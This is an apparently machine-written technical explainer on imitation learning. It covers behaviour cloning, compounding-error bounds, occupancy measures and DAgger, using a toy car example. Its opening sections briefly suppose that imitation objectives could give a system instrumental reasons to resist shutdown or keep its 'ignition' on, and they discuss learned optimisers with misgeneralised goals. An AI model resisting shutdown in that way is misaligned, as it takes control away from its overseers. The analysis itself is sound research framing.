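# Imitation learning, compounding errors and the drive to return to demonstrated states

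## What is being imitated, and what would count as a drive to return?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it. Engineers use it for robots, driving systems and animated characters, where showing a good performance is usually easier than writing rules for one. The demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert", may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written control program or another trained system.

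A learner eventually makes a mistake that puts it in a state the demonstrator never visited. Some learners then make compounding errors, while others return to familiar states and can look as if they are trying to get there. The central question is whether they literally are. Does imitation training give a system a long-run objective of being where the demonstrator would be, and would such an objective also give it reasons to resist shutdown or gather power?

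### States, policies and discounting

The standard description of such a task, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lays out for beginners, divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The horizon *T* is the last step, and is infinite for tasks without a natural end. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the agent also receives a number at each step, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

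$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. Textbooks call the discounted sum of rewards the "return", a separate meaning from returning to a state. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so an action's later consequences are ignored. A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards.

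Behaviour cloning needs no rewards. It treats the recordings as separate pairs, each a state and the action the demonstrator took in it, and fits the policy to them by supervised learning, as one would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. For a steering angle, the loss is typically the squared difference between the learner's angle and the demonstrator's, averaged over the pairs. This loss doesn't account for how an action affects later states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the training data cover demonstrated states but not the unseen ones that the policy's own errors produce, such as the view after a misaligned grasp, and that these can lead to further errors. On-policy imitation instead trains the learner on states that its own behaviour reaches, using either correct actions supplied by the demonstrator or a reward for resembling the demonstrator.

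### A car, a road and a verge

A toy example makes the later arguments easier to check. A car can be in one of three states: on the road, where all the recordings come from; on the verge, which the demonstrator never visited; or with its ignition off.

The learner copies the demonstrator almost perfectly, but at each step on the road it has a 0.01 probability of slipping onto the verge. From there it can steer back, which puts the car on the road at the next step, or carry on, which keeps it on the verge. Someone else can turn the ignition off at any point. "Off" is an absorbing state, meaning that once the car enters it, it never leaves.

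Behaviour cloning supplies no data about the verge, so the car's behaviour there depends on how the network happens to generalise. Suppose it carries on and never returns to the road. The chance that it is still on the road after 100 steps is then 0.99^100, or about 37%.

### The occupancy measure

To compare whole courses of behaviour, and not single actions, researchers count how much time a policy spends where. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as

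$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The sum on the right adds up, over all time steps, the probability that an agent following the policy is in state *s* at that step, with later steps discounted. The factor in front splits the total among the actions available in *s*. If the car starts on the road, nobody touches the ignition and γ = 0.99, the discounted totals for each state, summed over actions, are as follows.

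| Driver | Road | Verge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 100 | 0 |
| Learner that steers back | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Learner that carries on | 50.3 | 49.7 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Some papers multiply the entries by (1 − γ) to turn them into a probability distribution. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how people choose routes, does this and cautions against confusing the result with undiscounted visit counts, which suit a trip with a definite end. For the car, the undiscounted counts are similar. Over 100 steps, the learner that carries on spends about 63 on the road on average, and the learner that steers back spends about 99.

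The occupancy measure is useful because, for any reward that depends on the state and action, the expected total is the sum over state-action pairs of each pair's reward times its occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total under every such reward. The measure also helps distinguish two ideas of imitation that *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares. Behaviour cloning fits the first factor, π(a|s), to the demonstrator's data. Occupancy matching tries to make the whole product match the demonstrator's, including how often the policy reaches each state, which depends on its earlier actions.

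As Ho and Ermon note, one can recover the policy by dividing the occupancy of each action in a state by the total for that state. On the verge, the demonstrator's occupancies are all zero, so the division is undefined and the recordings don't show which action is right there. An objective that matches occupancies can still favour steering back, because time the learner spends on the verge reduces its occupancy of the road.

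### Behaviour, objective and internal goal

Return behaviour can be observed directly when a car leaves the demonstrated states and steers back to them. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes this in a cloned policy driving in a simulator. The car left its lane, or the road altogether, then turned back towards drivable surface, found the lane and resumed its route. The only remaining off-course examples in the training data came from start positions up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees out of line, deviations far smaller than those the car recovered from. The claim is based on watching the runs. The paper proposes measuring recovery by starting the car one, two or three metres to either side of the lane centre, at headings up to 30 degrees out, and recording how often and how fast it recovers.

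A return objective is a reward or loss used in training, summed over many steps, that improves when the agent gets back to demonstrated states. The toy car, for example, could receive a reward of 1 for every step that begins on the road and 0 for every step that begins on the verge. At γ = 0.99, the verge has a value of about 98 under a policy that steers back and 0 under one that carries on, so training favours steering back. At γ = 0, both actions have a value of 0 on the verge, so training favours neither.

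Training can also produce the behaviour without any such objective, and engineers at the chip company NVIDIA did this with a real car. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues recorded human drivers with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras showed the road as it would look from off-centre, and software generated further shifts and rotations. The team labelled each altered picture with a steering command that would bring the car back to the desired position and heading within two seconds. The network then learned by minimising the squared error between its command and the label for each picture. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. Bojarski and colleagues say that without these corrective examples a car slowly drifts off the road, but they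 report no road test of a network trained without them.

Both recipes can give the toy car the same policy, which is to drive on when on the road and steer back when on the verge. One engineer labels pictures of the verge "steer back" and fits a network to the labels. Another uses the road reward with γ = 0.99 and lets the car learn by trial and error. The two cars have the same occupancy measure, so no amount of footage could distinguish them, but only the second engineer used a return objective. In the NVIDIA system, the two-second plan was part of the procedure that computed the labels, and the loss contained no sum over future positions.

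Some methods fall in between. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, Park and Lee (2026) train robot policies that output a short sequence of future actions at once. They perturb the recorded readings of the robot's own position and tie only the later part of the predicted sequence to the original demonstration, leaving the earlier part free to make the correction. The loss spans several steps and rewards plans that end up back on the demonstrated path, but it scores predictions against existing recordings and never scores the states the robot actually reaches. This looks most like a return objective with a very short time horizon, though it would not count as one under a definition that requires scoring the real consequences of the robot's actions.

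The third notion concerns what is inside the trained policy. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Their example is a bottle cap. People designed it to keep water in, and it does so without searching for ways to do it. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The toy car's policy could be a two-row table, in which case it has no goal in this sense, even if a return objective produced it. It could also be a planner that predicts where each action leads and picks the one that ends on the road, and the footage would again be identical.

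An internal goal also wouldn't have to match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might pursue doors or red things, and both goals would fit its training equally well. The car's planner might likewise aim at demonstrated states or at dark asphalt. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) states more generally that several goals can be consistent with the same training feedback.

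Researchers disagree about what a system needs in order to have an internal goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* drops the requirement of explicit search. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also counts implicitly learned representations that function as a reward model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers only behaviour, and compares how probable a trajectory is under a goal-directed agent and under an unoptimised "device". That comparison provides little evidence when a system has only a couple of possible actions, as the car does on the verge.

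### Instrumental incentives

A commuter who wants to reach work on time keeps petrol in her car because an empty tank would make her late. She has an instrumental incentive to refuel, which is a reason to do something because it serves an objective, even though it isn't part of that objective. Starting the engine also wakes her neighbour every morning, but she has no incentive to cause this, since she would be just as punctual if the neighbour slept through it.

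Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the idea into a definition. They draw a diagram of causes containing a decision *D*, some other variable *X* and a utility *U*, the quantity that the objective rewards. An instrumental control incentive on *X* exists, for a given set of observations, if under every optimal policy

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

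The right-hand side is ordinary expected utility. On the left, *X* takes the value it would have had under some fixed decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stay as they are. If the two sides differ, influence through *X* matters to the score. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from *D* through *X* to *U*, though the path doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

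The car with the road reward has such a path, because steering affects position and position affects later reward. The car with labelled pictures has none, because the pictures are already on disk and the network's answer to one doesn't affect which picture comes next or how the loss scores it. So the two policies come from objectives with different incentives, even though no footage could tell them apart.

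Whether a trained policy acts on an incentive is a separate question from whether the incentive exists. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from instrumental control incentives, which concern whether optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling a variable. Keeping the ignition on may help achieve a return objective even if the resulting policy contains nothing about ignitions.

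### What evidence could bear on the question

The form of the training objective is the easiest evidence to check. Anyone with a description of the method can see whether the loss depends on where the learner's own actions lead, and over how many steps. This is enough to determine whether the method has an objective of returning to demonstrated states and which incentives that objective allows, but not how the policy works internally.

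Researchers can also retrain the car with a shorter horizon. If it stops steering back when γ falls to 0, its recovery depended on credit from later steps. If it still steers back, it can recover without that credit. The result also depends on when the reward arrives. In the toy example, the car can get back in a single step, so a bonus for landing on the road, rather than for starting a step there, would favour steering back even at γ = 0.

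The most telling experiment changes which actions lead back to the demonstrated states. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues judge most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way. Because the frozen policy does not adapt, they consider the agent to be the policy together with the training process.

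Suppose someone reverses the car's controls on the verge, so that "steer back" keeps it there and "carry on" leads to the road. Both frozen two-row tables fail. If the cars are retrained, the one with the road reward learns the new way back, while the one with labelled pictures repeats its mistake until a person corrects the labels. A policy that noticed the reversal and changed its action without retraining would be much better evidence of an internal goal. Failure to adapt is weaker evidence against one, because a planner with an outdated model of the controls would also get stuck on the verge.

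## Why does a cloned policy drift, and how fast do its errors grow?

A cloned policy's mistakes can carry it into states missing from its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Later researchers have found conditions under which losses grow much more slowly or much faster than this. The rate depends a good deal on whether the learner can match the demonstrator's action exactly or only closely.

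### The quadratic bound

Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for being on the road and 1 for being on the verge, and J(π) is a policy's expected total cost over *T* steps. For simplicity, we assume that the demonstrator's policy, π*, always takes the same action in the same state. Let *e*ₜ be the probability that the learner would act differently from the demonstrator in the state the demonstrator reaches at step *t*, and let ε be the average of *e*ₜ over the episode. An engineer could estimate ε by testing the learner on new recordings of the demonstrator.

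If the demonstrator and the learner run side by side from the same starting state, with the same random draws, they take the same actions, pass through the same states and incur the same costs until the learner's first mistake. That mistake can happen at step *t* only if the learner would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the demonstrator's state at step *t*, so the probability that it happens then is at most *e*ₜ.

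After that, the learner may be in states that no recording covers. A low ε implies nothing about its behaviour there, so the argument has to allow for the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Counting step *t* itself, that is *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up over all the times at which the first mistake could happen gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,e_t \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

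One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the learner can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the first sum is only about half of T²ε, because a mistake near the end spoils few steps.

The car from the previous section has an error rate of 0.01 on the road. The table gives the expected number of steps it spends on the verge in episodes of three different lengths.

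| Steps in the episode | T²ε | Half of T²ε | Car that never steers back | Car that returns in one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 900 | 10 |

The full bound of 100 is useless for a 100-step drive, because a car can't spend more than 100 steps on the verge anyway. The halved bound of 50 is closer but still too high, because it includes new slips by a car that has already left the road. The car spends about 63 of the 100 steps on the road and the other 37 on the verge.

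The time lost grows almost quadratically only at first. Lengthening the drive from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by more than 80, but by 1,000 steps the car is almost certainly off the road, and each further step adds about one more step of loss. The car that returns to the road has the same error rate while on it, but its losses grow in proportion to the length of the drive.

### LOOP, a problem that reaches the bound

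The toy car stays well under T²ε, but some learners don't. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from the 2010 paper in which the cloned policy's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem called LOOP that shows where such a cost can come from. The aim is to spend time in a state *s*₁, but the learner can instead enter a state *s*₂, for which it has no demonstrations, and keep making errors until the episode ends.

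Suppose the learner makes all of its mistakes in demonstrated states on the first step. It takes the wrong turn into *s*₂ with probability εT and copies the demonstrator perfectly in *s*₁. Its average error rate over the *T* states of a demonstration is still ε. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the learner takes the wrong turn 10% of the time and then loses all 100 steps, so its expected loss is 10, which equals T²ε. Doubling the episode length at the same average error rate doubles both the chance of a wrong turn and the time lost afterwards, so the expected loss rises to 40.

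A demonstrator who always moves towards *s*₁ can easily leave *s*₂. The cloned learner stays there only because it never saw that move. Swamy and colleagues contrast this with a problem they call CLIFF, where one mistake leads to an absorbing state that even the demonstrator could not leave. A learner that works only from recordings can lose on the order of T²ε in either problem. The difference matters once the learner trains on states it reaches itself, because recoverability, meaning how much a demonstrator could repair, then limits the damage.

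Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen about predicting a sequence. The program trains with the correct previous output as its input, but in use it has to rely on its own previous output. With an error rate of ε in training, the expected number of wrong outputs over *T* steps is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100 this is about 29. The same formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake makes them right again. Accidental recovery, with a one in a hundred chance at each step, therefore only reduces the toy car's 37 to 29. A program that writes text also uses its own earlier output as input, though text has complications that this example lacks.

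These are all worst cases or toy problems, and cloning often does better. Swamy and colleagues tried it on two simulated control tasks, and the cloned policies performed optimally given enough demonstrations. They think this suggests that the learner's states differed little from the demonstrator's.

### When more recordings remove the dependence on the horizon

The error rate ε in the formula T²ε need not stay fixed as the task gets longer, because it depends on the training data and a longer recording contains more examples. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra used this in 2024 to obtain a much more favourable result: under suitable conditions, cloning with log loss gives a performance guarantee that doesn't worsen with the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses this result alongside its own.

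Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the action the demonstrator took. The loss is about 0.01 if that probability was 0.99, about 4.6 if it was 0.01, and infinite if it was zero.

A simple case is enough to see the mechanism. Imagine *N* candidate policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state, with the demonstrator's own policy among them. Take a candidate that would depart from the demonstrator somewhere during an episode with probability *p*. It can agree with *n* independent recordings from start to finish only with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Log loss eliminates every candidate that disagrees with a recording even once. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that remains satisfies

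$$p \;\le\; \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

With a thousand candidates, a thousand recordings and δ = 0.01, the chance of any departure during an episode is at most about 1.2%. This bound is the same for episodes of 100 steps or 10,000, because the formula doesn't include the horizon. The quadratic argument bounds the chance of ever slipping by multiplying the error rate per step by *T*. Here the recordings limit that chance directly, because each one tests the candidate over a whole episode. By this standard, a policy like the toy car's, which leaves the road in 63% of 100-step episodes, has not had enough training.

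Several assumptions carry the result.

- The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy.
- The set of candidate policies must not become more complex as the task gets longer. A single driving rule used throughout the trip satisfies this. A separate rule for every step does not, since *N* choices at each of *T* steps make N^T candidates, and the logarithm then grows in proportion to *T*.
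- The total reward at stake in an episode must stay within a fixed range, as when a delivery either succeeds or fails. If every step is worth a point, the most the learner can lose from one departure is *T* points, and the guarantee grows in proportion to *T*. That is still much better than T².

Foster, Block and Misra also found, in experiments that included Atari video games, that performance relative to the demonstrator did not get worse as the horizon grew. But their argument does not address how a learner returns to demonstrated states after leaving them. A learner that meets their conditions may still act as badly as ever outside those states, and it does well because it rarely leaves them.

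### When small errors grow exponentially

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, and for them the picture is much less comfortable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors in some such tasks grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the physical system is forgiving. By forgiving they mean that the effect of any nudge on the system shrinks geometrically over time. Formally, for some constants *C* and ρ < 1, two runs of the system satisfy

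$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

where *x* is the state and *u* the control action. The first term is what remains of a difference in starting state, and the second is what remains of differences in the actions along the way. They require this both of the uncontrolled system and of the system with the demonstrator in charge.

The proof that errors can blow up even under this condition centers on two worlds that look identical in the recordings. Here they are for one choice of the constants, where *x* is a sideways offset, *y* is another coordinate, and *u* and *v* are the two control actions.

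| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next *x* | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next *y* | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Demonstrator's *u* | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Demonstrator's *v* | 0.3x | 0 |

The relevant demonstrations all begin with *x* = 0. In both worlds, the demonstrator then keeps *x* at 0 and lets *y* shrink by 40% a step. A learner can tell from these recordings that *u* should contain −0.3*y*, but not how *u* should respond to a sideways offset, because no offset ever occurs. Suppose it responds with *ax*, for some constant *a*. Each step then multiplies its offset by 1.2 + *a* in world A and by −0.95 + *a* in world B.

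These two factors are 2.15 apart, so no choice of *a* makes both of them less than 1 in absolute value. The best compromise is *a* = −0.125, which makes the offset grow by 7.5% a step in both worlds. If nothing else stopped it, the offset would be almost 1,400 times as large after 100 steps.

In world A, doing nothing would have been safe, because an offset in *x* pushes *y* the other way, and *y* then pushes *x* back. The demonstrator cancels this feedback with the −0.3*y* term and corrects *x* directly instead. The recordings contain the cancelling term but not the correction, so the learner copies only the cancelling term.

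In the full construction, the initial offset comes from another region of the task, where the demonstrator's action follows a curve that is hard to learn. With *n* recordings, the learner can reduce its average error on demonstrated states to a small amount εₙ, up to a constant factor. When it acts for itself over T steps, its cost is at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05^T εₙ and a fixed ceiling that depends on how sharply its policy is allowed to bend. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The bound needs a ceiling because a cost that cannot exceed 1 per step can't grow exponentially forever.

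The theorem applies to any learning algorithm that uses only the recordings, and not just to behaviour cloning, but it does need assumptions:

- The demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic.
- The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and cannot experiment with it or ask the demonstrator anything.
- The learner's policy depends smoothly on the current state alone, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state.

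It is also an existence result. Some tasks have this property, and the theorem gives no estimate of how common they are.

Dropping the third assumption can help. In simulations of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies and action chunking both did better than ordinary cloning. Diffusion policies produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the system again, and this avoided exponential error growth. Ordinary cloning performed worse in use as training went on, even while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random control inputs did better in the long run than any of the learned policies, which makes sense in a system that settles down when left alone.

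The right demonstrations can also limit compounding, even for plain cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for cases where the demonstrator's states are sufficiently spread out in every direction and the demonstrator reliably brings the system back from disturbances. A few recordings that started with a sideways offset would have been enough to tell the two worlds above apart. But if the uncontrolled system is unstable, there are tasks with enough dimensions that no method can learn from recordings alone, and the error can double with each step until it reaches a ceiling.

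### Why the two results are compatible

The log-loss argument depends on the learner exactly matching the demonstrator's actions, usually for a whole episode. That is realistic when the choice is between "left" and "right". But a learner that outputs a steering angle may produce 10.01 degrees where the demonstrator chose 10, and a loss that counts only exact matches penalizes this as much as an output of 90 degrees.

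Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simple regression problem. A learner sees *n* noiseless samples of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, where the function's slope is never steeper than 1. The learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n. Yet for any *n*, there are functions of this kind for which its chance of being exactly right at a new point is zero. For such a function, the probability *p* that the learner departs from the demonstrator at least once during an episode is 1, so neither the log-loss guarantee nor the quadratic bound rules out the learner losing all its reward.

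The results define "small error" differently. Foster, Block and Misra assume that the learner can make departures from the expert rare. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that always departs by tiny amounts, which the system and the policy together may shrink or enlarge. Rounding every action to the nearest tenth of a degree would make exact matches possible again, but rounding introduces its own error, which may also compound exponentially.

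### What errors did in twelve simulated tasks

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether robots' errors shrink or grow in twelve manipulation tasks. The tasks came from three simulated benchmarks and included hanging up a tool, opening a drawer and turning on a tap. The preprint appeared in October 2026 and is by a single independent researcher, so others still need to confirm its numbers.

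At many states, Goyal added a small random error to the movement part of one action. The error matched the size of a trained policy's typical prediction error, or a proxy for it in the two tasks that had no trained policy. In the first condition, the robot carried out the rest of its planned actions without new observations, and Goyal tracked its distance from an undisturbed run. A state counted as "shrinking" if the fitted trend over the next 24 steps showed this distance at least halving, and as "growing" if it showed the distance at least doubling, provided the direction was statistically clear. All other states counted as unresolved. The ranges below cover all the tasks and include states from both the demonstrations and the policies' own runs.

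| Steps tracked, without replanning | Error shrinks | Error grows | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0–5.5% | 3–31% | 67–96% |
| 8 | 0–7% | 40–85% | 14–54% |

The two rows differ so much because most of the growth happens early. The disturbed robot typically moves away from the undisturbed one within a few steps, and the gap then levels off without closing. A short window captures mainly the rise, while a long one averages the rise with the flat part. Most of the unresolved states in the 24-step row are therefore due to a weak trend rather than noisy data. In the block-lifting task, for example, 78% of the demonstration states had a trend too weak to count as halving or doubling.

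In the second condition, the policy replanned at every step after the disturbance, so it could try to correct it. Goyal could test this in the ten tasks for which a policy was available. The error clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task, while in hundreds of others it didn't. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing, but the state then usually moved into the unresolved group. In almost no states did the error clearly grow without replanning and clearly shrink with it.

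Most often, an error stayed roughly as large as it had become, which fits neither of the simple accounts well. Errors did not generally explode, at least over 24 steps. Nor did they fade as they would in the systems of Simchowitz and colleagues, whose simulations relied on that fading to make action chunking work. If fresh errors all pushed in the same direction at each step, the total displacement would grow steadily, and a penalty proportional to it would add up quadratically. But Goyal disturbed each run only once, so we can't tell from the measurements whether successive errors accumulate or cancel.

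The measurements also don't quite test whether a policy returns to demonstrated states, because they compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed one. A robot arm can complete its task by a slightly different route, so the two runs can stay apart while both remain among states that the demonstrator would have visited. If the result from the second condition holds up, it does show that these policies did not reliably cancel their own small errors. Goyal notes that the policies trained for individual tasks had learned from demonstrations without deliberate disturbances or recovery examples, and suggests adding both.

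### What cloning leaves open in undemonstrated states

Two versions of the toy car that behave differently only on the verge have the same cloning loss, because the loss contains no term for the verge. Better training on the same recordings can make the car leave the road less often, but the loss still doesn't measure whether the car returns.

A cloned policy can still act much as the demonstrator would in states near the demonstrated ones. If neither the demonstrator's action nor the learner's can change by more than *L* per unit of distance between states, and the two differ by *e* in some demonstrated state, then at a distance *d* from that state they can differ by at most *e* + 2*Ld*. The learner therefore stays close to what the demonstrator would do just outside the recordings, but can differ more further away. This kind of generalisation may be how the cloned car in the CARLA simulator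 found its way back from positions far outside its remaining training examples.

But a learner can drift even when its actions are close to the right ones. In world A, with a sideways offset of 0.001, the demonstrator applies a correction of −0.0012 and the best-compromise learner applies −0.000125. The two actions differ by only about 0.001, but the first removes the offset at once and the second lets it grow. The recordings contain no offsets, so training on them could not have penalised the difference. To train the learner to return, someone has to supply examples from off the path, as NVIDIA's engineers did with their altered pictures, or let the learner leave the path and give it feedback on what it does there.

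## How does correction by a live demonstrator teach recovery?

An engineer can get examples of recovery into the training data by letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator what the learner should have done in each state it reached. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which is still a standard remedy for compounding errors.

### The DAgger loop

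1. The demonstrator performs the task and the learner trains on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The demonstrator labels every state the learner visited with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

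The toy car that never steers back spends an average of 37 steps on the verge during its first 100-step drive. The demonstrator labels each of those states "steer back". If the next policy fits those labels, it spends about one step in 100 on the verge.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and the learner computed its own steering as a linear function of a shrunken game image. When the learner was trained only to copy the person's laps, more laps didn't make it fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With one lap of new data per round, DAgger produced a policy that almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

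In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well back. Its recordings never showed Mario standing against an obstacle, and the cloned learner often got stuck there. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies jumped free. Letting the planner take some of the actions during data collection, with its share halving each round, raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Ross and colleagues suggest that this freed Mario more often in the early rounds and so produced more varied data.

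### Why the loop settles down

Each new policy reaches new states, so its training data are always slightly out of date. A car retrained only on its latest drive might overcorrect to the left, then to the right, and never improve. DAgger keeps the old data as well. The proof that this works comes from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose losses become known only afterwards.

Each round can be treated as one decision, in which the engineer commits to a policy and lets it drive. The policy's loss for the round is its disagreement with the demonstrator in the states it reached. Average regret is the average loss of the policies used minus the average loss of the single policy that, in hindsight, would have done best on the same states. Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best up to now. If the loss is strongly convex, which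 roughly means bowl-shaped with no flat stretches, the average regret of this strategy shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*N* over *N* rounds.

Let ε_N be the average loss of that best policy in hindsight. As the regret vanishes, the average loss of the policies used falls to ε_N or below, and at least one of them does as well as the average. Each policy's loss was measured on its own drive, so that policy agrees with the demonstrator in the places it goes itself, and cloning never measures this agreement.

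The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. If no available policy can match the demonstrator's labels on the verge, because the learner is too simple or its camera shows too little, more rounds won't help. Deep networks also violate the convexity assumption, at least when the loss is treated as a function of their weights.

### What one mistake costs

Agreeing with the demonstrator most of the time is worth little if a single disagreement ruins the drive. Swamy and colleagues capture this with a recoverability constant, *H*. Let *f*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then letting the demonstrator finish the episode. There is one such function for each reward the task might have. The problem is *H*-recoverable if, for every state, action and function *f* in the set,

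$$\left| f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^*(s)}\left[f(s,a')\right] \right| < H$$

Replacing one of the demonstrator's actions with any other changes the total reward by less than *H*. If each step is worth a point, *H* is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to repair a mistake. *H* depends on the reward as well as the demonstrator. For example, scraping a car door has no effect on the reward if only the car's position matters, but lowers it for the rest of the trip if the paintwork matters too.

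Ross and colleagues use a one-sided version of this quantity that covers only states the learner reaches. With *H* in its place, their guarantee is that, after enough rounds, one of DAgger's policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; H\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where the last term doesn't grow with the length of the task, *T*. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *HT*.

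The product comes from comparing drives in which the learner starts and the demonstrator takes over partway. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action to choose. The learner's choice differs from the demonstrator's with some small probability, and a different choice adds at most *H* to the loss, because the demonstrator drives from then on. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes *T* such changes, so together they add at most *H* times *T* times the average error rate. Each mistake is counted at the step where it happens, so the term for the first mistake doesn't have to cover later ones, as it does in the quadratic bound.

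If the toy car takes a wrong action and the demonstrator then drives, the car spends one step on the verge, so *H* is about 1. The car that never steers back has an error rate of 1% on the demonstrator's states but about 37% on its own, because carrying on is wrong whenever the car is on the verge. Multiplying 37% by 100 steps gives 37, the number of steps it actually spends there. The car that steers back has an error rate of about 1% on its own states and spends one step on the verge.

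If the verge were a ravine that even the demonstrator could not leave, as in the CLIFF problem, the car would lose every remaining step after one mistake. *H* would be as large as *T*, and the bound would be quadratic again. A car with a 0.001 chance of going over at each step loses an average of 4.8 steps in a 100-step drive and 18.7 in a 200-step drive. With a verge it can leave in one step, it would lose about 0.1 and 0.2 steps. Mario faces both kinds of problem, because he can jump free of an obstacle but a fall into a gap ends the attempt.

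Swamy and colleagues prove that a live demonstrator can't remove this difficulty. In some CLIFF-type problems, a fixed error rate on a single state causes a loss that grows with *T*². To keep the loss proportional to *T*, the learner has to make mistakes less often as the task gets longer.

### Noise and human takeover

DAgger is difficult for a human demonstrator, who has to label steering angles for a car that doesn't respond to them. It also requires letting an unreliable learner drive. Two later methods reduce these problems.

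DART, which Michael Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves the demonstrator in control but adds random noise to the actions that reach the robot. In driving, the noise pushes the car towards the verge, the driver steers back, and the recording stores the driver's intended action, without the noise. DART tunes the noise to resemble the errors a trained learner makes. The resulting data contain recoveries that ordinary cloning can learn from. But random noise may not take the car where a learner's systematic mistakes would, and a skilled demonstrator keeps most deviations small.

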